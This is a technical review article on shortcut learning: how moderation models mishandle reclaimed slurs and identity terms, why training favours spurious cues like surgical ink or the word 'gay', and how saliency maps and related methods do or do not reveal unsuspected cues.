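Slurs are harder to classify than words like "gay" because contempt is part of their usual meaning, but members of the group a slur targets may reclaim it and use it among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether current moderation systems can tell reclaimed uses from contemptuous ones.

The test used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate, a dataset whose contributors wrote text to fool hate-speech detectors, so the test may be harder than ordinary moderation. For each post, at least five people from the relevant group had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the author belonged to that group.

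Chance and Chang compared the majority's answer with the output of four general language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all the posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04.

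About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with a longer prompt that included definitions.

WildGuard, an open moderation model, did worst. It flagged every reclaimed post and, judging by its 37% accuracy, about nine in ten derogatory ones. The test cannot show whether the slurs triggered the flags, because every post contained a slur and Chance and Chang did not try the same posts with the slur replaced. They also had to treat WildGuard's "harmful request" flag as meaning "derogatory", because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots.

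The study tests the definition more directly. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma takes its policy as ordinary text input, so a user can change the definition without retraining the model. Its hate-speech policy mentions racial slurs. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy.

Under the new policy, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were 0.15 and 0.13. If the original policy had been the main problem, the scores of derogatory posts should have stayed about the same. The new policy worked much like a higher threshold, which let more reclaimed posts through but also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

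Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, gives another reason to doubt that a better-worded definition would be enough. Its policy defines hate as text that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. A slur that group members use affectionately does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

The human raters, however, knew to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt did not tell the models this. Some of the disagreement may come from that missing information. The longer prompt added both this information and the definitions, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. With that prompt, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed more with the raters, but Llama 3 mostly changed labels that had been right.

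### Do language models still react to identity terms?

A large language model was trained on far more harmless uses of "gay" than the 2017 classifiers were, so we might expect it to make fewer mistakes with the word. Wang and colleagues measured how often such models flag harmless text, as did Hu. Most of the models they tested were well behind the best available in 2026, but small, cheap models are attractive for moderation because websites have so many comments to check.

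Wang and colleagues first looked at the role of offensive words (insults, slurs and profanity). They asked GPT-4o whether each of 30,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset was toxic. Human raters had judged all of these comments harmless.

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| With an offensive word | 1,381 | 674 (49%) |
| Without an offensive word | 28,619 | 1,589 (6%) |

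Comments with an offensive word were almost nine times as likely to cause a false alarm as comments without one. But they were rare, so 70% of the false alarms came from comments with no offensive word. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because comments that contain them may be ruder in other ways too.

The researchers then took short harmless comments without offensive words and asked three models to describe who might write each comment and in what situation. They measured whether the described scene was closer in meaning to a given topic than the comment was. They then compared comments that the model had wrongly flagged with comments that it had correctly passed.

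Politics stood out in the scenes for wrongly flagged comments. Racial topics differed much less, and the difference for the topic of Black people was close to zero in all three models. These results show which topics accompany false alarms but don't establish what causes them. Wang and colleagues stress that an imagined scene is not a record of how the model reached its decision.

To look for a cause, they ran a counterfactual test. They took 5,000 harmless comments and put different openings in front of each, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". The table shows how often each model rated the resulting comments as toxic.

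| Opening | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("someone commented") | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| "a Democrat commented" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| "a Republican commented" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The largest difference from the neutral opening was about 1.2 percentage points, enough to more than double GPT-3.5's false positive rate. This is evidence that the models relied on a cue about the speaker and the setting. The researchers did not test openings that named a race, a religion or a sexual orientation, so the results do not show whether the models still react to the words that misled Perspective.

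Hu's *Safety-Flag* is more relevant to those words. It combines about 200 items from each of seven existing safety tests, half harmful and half harmless. One of the tests, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about groups. Hu asked six open language models whether to flag each item.

| Model | Harmless ToxiGen statements wrongly flagged | Harmless items wrongly flagged, average of all seven tests | Toxic ToxiGen statements missed |
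|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 85% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 10% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral both flagged a statement that begins "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do". This resembles the error that West found in Perspective, but Llama may have flagged the statement because it flags almost everything, rather than because the statement mentions being gay. It also flagged every harmless item in a test about everyday moral choices, where identity terms have no special role.

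If identity terms caused a large share of the false alarms, we would expect the rates on ToxiGen to be clearly higher than the averages. Only Mistral had a large gap, and its false alarm rate was slightly higher, at 65%, on a general safety test called Aegis. OLMo made far fewer false alarms on ToxiGen than elsewhere, but it missed most of the attacks and labelled the sentence about disabled children safe.

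Some of the false alarms came from the answer letters rather than the content. In Hu's standard prompt, the models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Hu did not repeat the swap on ToxiGen, so we don't know how much of Llama's 94% false alarm rate there also depended on the letters.

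Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms. On the six test sets Hu considered suitable for them, four such models wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the general models. But two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful items. GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent commercial model tested on all seven test sets, wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones.

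WildGuard, another of the four, wrongly flagged only 13% of harmless items in Hu's tests, but it flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's. Hu does not break the results down by group or dialect.

None of these studies changed only the identity term in a harmless sentence and compared the models' outputs, so they don't show how much current models rely on the terms themselves.

### Filters and guardrails

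Classifiers also filter the text that language models train on. Other classifiers, called guardrails, check a finished model's inputs and outputs. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

Two of the four filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two were trained classifiers. The table shows how often six of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned different people. It leaves out the seventh, a filter that flagged almost nothing.

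| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| List of sexual words (Shutterstock) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

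All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often. The gaps between regions were wider. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. Dolma's classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, did not flag mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people.

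Identity terms are only one possible cause of these unequal flag rates. The list of sexual words checks only whether a sentence contains a listed word, so its higher rate for transgender people means that sentences about them contained such words more often, perhaps because many came from pornographic sites. The guardrails tended to agree with this list, so sexual content could also explain much of the gap in their flag rates.

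Many of the sentences may contain no identity term, because Stranisci and colleagues also counted named people, whose gender and country of birth they looked up in the Wikidata database. A flag also doesn't always mean toxicity. Among sentences that passed all four filters, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property.

It is also unclear which sentences the percentages describe. The researchers say they calculated them for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77%. If the sample included only flagged sentences, the rates would not apply to ordinary web text.

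Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The true share of unnecessary flags could be quite different, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The overall figures also do not show whether the students would have kept a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people than of those about anyone else.

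The students had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it. Their answers therefore do not correct the toxicity labels. They gave the sexual objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove 41 sentences, and they wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible. A filter's developers would have to choose between these aims before anyone could count its errors on such sentences.

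## Why does training favour such cues?

Training rewards a network only for reproducing the labels in its training data, and ink marks, coloured patches and words such as "gay" help it do that. Simple counts show how much these cues help, but that explains only part of why networks rely on them. Experiments since 2020 have found networks relying on a cue far more than its statistical value would justify, even when the same input contained better evidence.

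### What the cues are worth

The estimate that 58% of Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic comes from Bayes' rule. It combines the word counts that Dixon and colleagues made with the 9.6% share of toxic comments in their test set:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The 3% is a rounded figure, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 48% to 67%.

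The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the cue separately from how common toxic comments are. It is the share of toxic comments that contain the word, divided by the share of harmless comments that contain it. Of every 100,000 comments, about 500 contain "gay", including 288 of the 9,600 toxic comments (3%) and 212 of the 90,400 harmless ones (0.23%). The ratio is about 13, so finding the word in a comment multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13.

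The coloured patches were an even stronger cue. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used, 11.5% of the lesions were malignant overall. None of the lesions pictured with a patch were malignant, compared with 19.5% of those pictured without one.

Training uses this information to lower the loss, which is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The table compares a classifier that gives every example the same score with one whose score depends only on the cue.

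| Cue | Examples with the cue | Average loss without the cue | Average loss with the cue | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "gay" | 0.5% | 0.316 | 0.313 | 1% |
| A coloured patch | 41% | 0.357 | 0.291 | 19% |

The patch alone reduces the loss by almost a fifth, without any information about the lesion. The word "gay" reduces the overall loss very little because so few comments contain it, but it halves the loss on those comments, from 1.39 to 0.68, so training still favours using it.

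The optimiser makes this gain in small steps. In a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, each comment containing "gay" shifts that word's weight in proportion to the gap between the comment's label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and its current score. If every comment starts at 0.096, a toxic comment shifts the weight up by 0.904 units and a harmless one shifts it down by 0.096. About 58 of every 100 comments with the word are toxic, so the upward shifts add up to 52 units and the downward shifts to 4. The weight keeps rising until the average score of these comments reaches 0.58, where the upward and downward shifts cancel.

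### Why "I am a gay man" scores so high

Most comments contain other evidence that can offset a single word. If we treat words as independent evidence, we can add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios to the log odds that an average comment is toxic.

An average comment starts at log-odds of −2.24, or a 9.6% probability of being toxic. The word "gay" adds 2.55, which raises the log-odds to 0.31 and the probability to 58%. The other words in "I am a gay man" are probably about as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, so they add almost nothing and the probability stays near 58%. In a longer comment, "gay" would still add 2.55, but the comment might also contain four words that are each twice as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones. Each would subtract 0.69, and the probability would fall to about 8%.

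A neural network can learn from context that "gay" after "I am a" means something different from "gay" in an insult. Dixon and colleagues point out that their networks could use context this way, but that with too little data, training produced no error signal that would make them do so. By the estimate above, only about 270 of the 127,820 training comments were harmless and contained the word. Those comments varied in subject and length, so few would have resembled a plain statement of identity.

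### A worked example with ink

Skin images usually contain better evidence than ink, namely the lesion. A small invented example shows why training uses the ink anyway.

Suppose that half of the training images show melanomas. A feature *x* measures the lesion. It averages +1 for melanomas and −1 for benign lesions, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *s*. A second feature *c* is +1 if the image contains ink and −1 if it doesn't, and it matches the diagnosis in 90% of images. The noise in *x* is unrelated to the ink. Logistic regression combines the two features into a probability:

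P(melanoma) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*c*))

With enough data, the classifier's weights converge to *w*₁ = 2/*s*² for the lesion and *w*₂ = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for ink. The last two columns of the table compare this classifier with one that uses only the lesion, at a clinic where ink matches the diagnosis in only 10% of images.

| Noise in the lesion feature (*s*) | Weight on lesion | Weight on ink | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy when the link reverses | Accuracy using the lesion alone |
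|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.00 | 2.20 | 98.8% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 93.0% | 51.3% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 90.1% | 14.0% | 69.1% |

The weight on ink is the same in every row, but how often the lesion can outweigh it varies. When *s* is 2, a melanoma without ink needs a lesion value above 4.4 to score over 0.5, and fewer than one in twenty reach it. When *s* is 0.5, the lesion usually outweighs the ink, so the shortcut does little harm.

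Training worked correctly in each of these cases, because no classifier that uses these two features can be more accurate on data like the training data. A developer who used the lesion alone would lose 9 points of test accuracy in the middle row and 21 in the bottom row, and would see no benefit until the classifier was used in a clinic with different habits.

### Does the cue add anything to the true feature?

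The example assumes that the lesion feature is noisy, so the ink adds information that the lesion lacks. This is plausible for real ink, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the Heidelberg experiment to make the point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A doctor who marks a lesion may know things that the picture doesn't show, such as how the mole has changed. The classifier with the best possible score on the training distribution would then have to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the training task conflicts with what the clinic needs.

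In other tasks, the input contains enough information to determine the label. A careful reader can usually tell "I am gay" from an insult without knowing how often "gay" appears in abuse. A good enough network would therefore not need the shortcut, so we still have to explain why training produces it.

Bombari and Mondelli answer this question mathematically for linear regression. In their model, the label depends only on the true feature and noise, while the spurious feature is correlated with the true one. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the true feature with an unrelated one and check whether the output still follows the old label. With photographs, this would mean replacing a boat with a truck, keeping the blue water behind it, and checking whether the model still tends to predict "boat".

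With more data than parameters and no regularisation, this measure is zero on average, so the model learns nothing spurious. Developers add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to reduce overfitting, and it changes this result. If two features are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to a squared penalty, while a weight of ½ on each adds only ½ in total. The penalty therefore moves some weight onto the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

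The effect is larger when the spurious feature is "simple", which in this theory means it varies strongly along a few directions. A background that is either all blue or all green is an extreme case. The proofs cover linear regression on normally distributed data, but experiments on coloured digits and small photographs gave similar results.

### Simplicity bias

Networks with hidden layers can ignore the better evidence altogether. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using features of measurable complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, and a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

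Researchers trained networks on a dataset with 50 features, each enough to determine the label. One feature was of the simplest kind, and the other 49 were more complex, with five bands each. The researchers then shuffled the values of a feature between examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, which shows that they were able to learn them.

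Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks, and four standard image networks classified the pairs using only the digit. The photographs also contained enough information to classify most pairs correctly. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, was right 95.4% of the time when it had to learn from the vehicles alone.

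In a further experiment, the researchers added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%, which rules out the explanation that they simply used the most reliable feature. Unlike the ink in the worked example, this shortcut lowered accuracy even on data like the training data.

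Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real data do so much damage because they are simple. This is plausible for a coloured patch or a single word, but their own datasets are artificial. The skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested also relied less on the simple cue than Shah and colleagues' models did, since it still classified most benign lesions as benign without their patches.

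Simple features are also hard to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity bias may cause harm even without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can do worse on one group just because that group's examples are more complex for it, even if the data are balanced. If so, adding harmless comments until every identity term has the same share of toxic examples might not give every group the same error rate.

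### Predictive or easy to extract?

A network may rely on a spurious feature only as much as the data warrant, as the logistic regression did. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates this warranted reliance from the excess. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

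They generated data with a core feature and a shortcut feature and set the predictivity and availability of each. To make a feature more available, they amplified its contribution to the input, for example by repeating it. They then calculated shortcut bias, which is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier.

When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias. Linear models had very little, but adding a single hidden layer with a standard non-linear function was enough to produce it.

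Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for the trade-off. A network with ReLU hidden units, a common type, relies more on the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's availability and μ is the distance from each class's average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the network relies more on the second feature if it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the first.

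The derivation assumes an extremely wide two-layer network with very little spread within each class, and it approximates the network's behaviour. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that Hermann and colleagues analyse. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size.

Image tests support the general idea. In one, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours were related to the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle when it covered more of the image, even when the square was more predictive. In another, the network learned to classify birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and it responded to the background more than an optimal classifier would. When the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour, accuracy improved on birds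 with mismatched backgrounds.

Coloured patches are large and vivid, so this explanation suits them well. It is harder to apply to scale bars, which are thin and cover few pixels, yet one scale bar design reduced the specificity of Moleanalyzer-pro to zero. Size in the picture therefore can't be the only thing that makes a feature available. None of the skin studies measured how available ink, rulers or patches were to the networks.

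Availability may also be less separate from predictivity than these experiments imply. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut while varying its correlation with the true label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. On this measure, the perfect association between patches and benign lesions would have made the patches more available. However, when a dataset contained more than one shortcut, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than another. The bird pictures were such a dataset, because the large number of land birds acted as an extra shortcut.

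### When a large network can memorise the exceptions

A shortcut gives the wrong answer on some training examples, such as an unmarked melanoma or a harmless comment containing "gay". Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a large enough network can memorise these exceptions and still rely on the shortcut.

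The researchers trained models of different sizes on three datasets. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair was correlated with being a woman. The second dataset contained birds on land and water backgrounds, and the third was synthetic. To help the rare groups, they weighted the training loss so that each combination of label and cue counted equally.

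| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error (a small model) | Worst-group error of large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models made no errors on the training data and had a lower average test error than the small models, but they performed worst on the rare groups. A developer who looked only at average error would have chosen them.

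Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many training images a model would have to memorise. A model that must fit every image has to memorise the ones for which its cue gives the wrong answer. In the worked example, ink gives the wrong answer on 100 of every 1,000 training images. If *s* is 2, the lesion alone gives the wrong answer on about 309, so using the ink requires less memorising. If *s* is 0.5, that number falls to about 23, and using the lesion requires less.

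The researchers analysed logistic regression models with enough spare parameters to fit every training example. Training such a model favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds to the weights. They proved that this solution uses the cue if the true feature is noisy and exceptions to the cue are rare. Experiments on synthetic data confirmed that both conditions matter. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better than smaller ones on the group with the lowest accuracy.

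In the comment data, the exceptions to the rule that "gay" means toxic are the 270 or so harmless comments containing the word, few enough for a large network to memorise. No malignant training image had a coloured patch, so the rule that a patch means benign was never wrong in training.

Sagawa and colleagues showed that giving more weight to the exceptions may not help if the network can memorise them. The effect of network size depends on this weighting, which neither Dixon's network nor Nauta's used. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high error on the worst group at every size, so their result does not show that a smaller toxicity classifier would have treated the word "gay" more fairly.

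Regularisation reduced worst-group error in these large models, whereas Bombari and Mondelli found that it increases reliance on the spurious feature. The two results are compatible because, in the unregularised case they analysed, the data outnumber the parameters and the model cannot memorise. For a certain class of larger models, they proved that the extra parameters act like an added penalty on the weights. Size can therefore also affect reliance on the spurious feature under ordinary training, at least in regression.

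### Same data, different shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues asked how much the outcome varies when developers repeat the same training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that sets both the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

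In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to classify skin conditions in clinical photographs, changing only the random starting weights of the layers added for this task. They then compared the networks' accuracy on each skin type in the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it reacts to sun. The networks differed more in accuracy on some skin types, especially II and IV, than they did overall.

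Small groups vary more by chance, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation to expect.

| Skin type | Images | Probability of at least this much variation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and four independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. The experiment also compared skin types, not images with and without artefacts, so it doesn't show that reliance on ink varies between training runs.

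Their evidence from language models is stronger and closer to the problem with identity terms. They trained BERT, a language model, from scratch five times and then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models had almost the same accuracy. To test for a gender shortcut, the researchers measured how much closer each model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to a sentence about someone in a particular profession, such as a nurse. They then correlated these differences with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models and was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model could perform well on the task without a strong gender shortcut.

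This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in networks with non-linear hidden layers. But they report averages over ten runs, and individual networks can differ considerably even when the average is biased. Some of the variation in BERT also came from the first stage of training, on general text, before it had seen any labelled examples. Two developers who adapt different copies of such a model to detect toxic comments could therefore get the same test accuracy but different errors on identity terms.

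## Which methods find a cue that nobody suspected?

Two networks trained on the same data can end up with different shortcuts, so someone has to check each trained classifier for the cues it uses. People found the best-known cues by noticing or guessing something. Stanford researchers noticed that their algorithm classified lesions as malignant more often when the picture contained a ruler. Members of the public typed sentences into Perspective's demo and compared the toxicity scores. The Heidelberg researchers suspected that surgical ink was a cue, so they photographed the same moles with and without it.

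Editing an input is the most direct way to confirm that a classifier uses a suspected cue, but it tests only the cue that someone chose to edit. Dixon and colleagues' templates tested only 51 identity terms. The Heidelberg group's experiment tested only ink, and the group needed a separate study to find that scale bars also raised scores. To find an unsuspected cue, researchers need a method that produces candidates, which they can then test with edits.

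### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its part in the output, so a person can study it without having a cue in mind. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixels' numbers add up to the score:

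Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x* and *R*ₚ is the share that goes to pixel *p*.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this method on classifiers of everyday photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language. One classifier, of an older type than deep networks, recognised horses very well. Its saliency maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed even though the collection of 9,963 images was widely used.

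The researchers then confirmed the suspicion by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from the same horse pictures hardly changed a deep network's output.

The Heidelberg group's heat maps also highlighted ink, but the researchers already suspected ink. Someone who suspected nothing would have to look through the maps one at a time and recognise that a detail in some of them was out of place.

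### Grouping thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of this search with a method called spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar saliency maps.

1. Compute a saliency map for every picture of one class, such as "horse".
2. Measure how similar the maps are and link each map to those most like it.
3. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many separate groups there are. This step relies on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links, where a large gap between one eigenvalue and the next suggests distinct groups.
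4. Plot the groups and have a person look at examples from each.

The method found four groups among the horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding scenery in another. The other two groups contained source tags, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The method also found a cue in the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. Even a careful search of the original photographs would not have found this cue, because the developers added the padding afterwards.

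Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They scored each class by how cleanly its maps separated into groups, so that people could inspect the most suspicious classes first. To check the ranking, they looked for artefacts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of an artefact, but some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts too.

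A test with handwritten digits showed the same weakness. The researchers trained ten networks, each on data in which a fifth of the examples of one digit were coloured. The method detected most of the colour cues but missed the one in the network trained with coloured 8s, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

The method can also rank harmless groups first. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 groups contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the suspicious cue, men's bare upper bodies. A person had to decide which group was a problem, and with skin images that person would need to know dermatology.

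Anders and colleagues also applied their approach to the ISIC 2019 images. They list the coloured patches, which they call "bandaids", among the artefacts that occur naturally in such collections. Other researchers had already labelled these patches by hand, so this is better evidence that the approach can recover a known cue than discover a new one.

Patches may also be an easy case, because they are vivid and usually lie near the edge of the picture. Ink can appear anywhere around a lesion, so the maps of two inked lesions may not look alike. Anders and colleagues found that cues with a fixed position separated best in maps of the pixels, while more varied cues, such as the bare upper bodies, separated better in maps of the network's deeper layers. A search for ink might therefore have to cover several layers.

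#### Why odd pictures are not enough

A simpler method is to look for training pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. Anders and colleagues tried this after adding a small grey square to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a standard collection. The method did no better than chance at finding the pictures with the square (AUC 0.50).

They then added the square to 10% of all the pictures and labelled every altered picture "aeroplane", as a saboteur might. The same search now found the altered pictures almost perfectly, because a frog labelled "aeroplane" looks unlike the other aeroplanes. Most shortcuts are more like an aeroplane with a grey square, which still looks like an aeroplane. An inked melanoma, for example, still looks like a melanoma, so it doesn't stand out from the rest of its class.

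### Generated pictures and automatic labels

A saliency map shows where a cue is, but not always what it is. If a map highlights the skin around a lesion, the network could be responding to the skin's colour, its texture or the sharpness of the photograph.

Generated counterfactual images can help reveal an unsuspected cue. Researchers train a second network to redraw a picture so that the classifier's score rises or falls, while changing as little else as possible. Dermatologists can then compare the two versions and describe the differences. Nobody has to name a cue beforehand, because the second network finds what changes the score. It may alter several features at once, though, for example by darkening the lesion and reddening the surrounding skin. The researchers would then have to edit each feature separately to learn which one affected the score. The method also can't reveal a cue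 that the second network is unable to draw.

Another approach is to test so many possible cues that nobody has to choose among them. Janizek and colleagues did this for large multimodal models with visual concept ranking, which uses a captioning model and a long list of words. The method led them to surgical ink even though the list had no close term for it.

It works less well for cues that people cannot see, such as the subtle differences in equipment that Bissoto and colleagues suspected. A captioning model trained on human descriptions may have no word that even roughly describes such a difference.

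### Do explanations help people who don't know the cue?

People found the horse tag by studying such maps, but one success doesn't show how often they overlook a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using cues they had planted.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to estimate bone age. The researchers added one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

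The researchers then compared saliency maps from the two kinds of network on pictures with a hospital tag. They measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity index on which identical pictures score 1. As a rule of thumb, they counted scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Type of saliency map | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: network ignores the tag | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores the tag |
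|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, and with dogs the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. A heat map that highlights ink is therefore weak evidence that a skin classifier relies on ink. The Heidelberg group's matched photographs are much stronger evidence. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no clear outline.

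Adebayo and colleagues also looked at pictures without the cue, which might be all that an unsuspecting engineer has. They conclude that the maps would not warn the engineer about a tag or stripes, but their figures are less clear. For hands, three of the four methods produced maps whose similarity between flawed and sound networks was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one network would have no sound one to compare it with.

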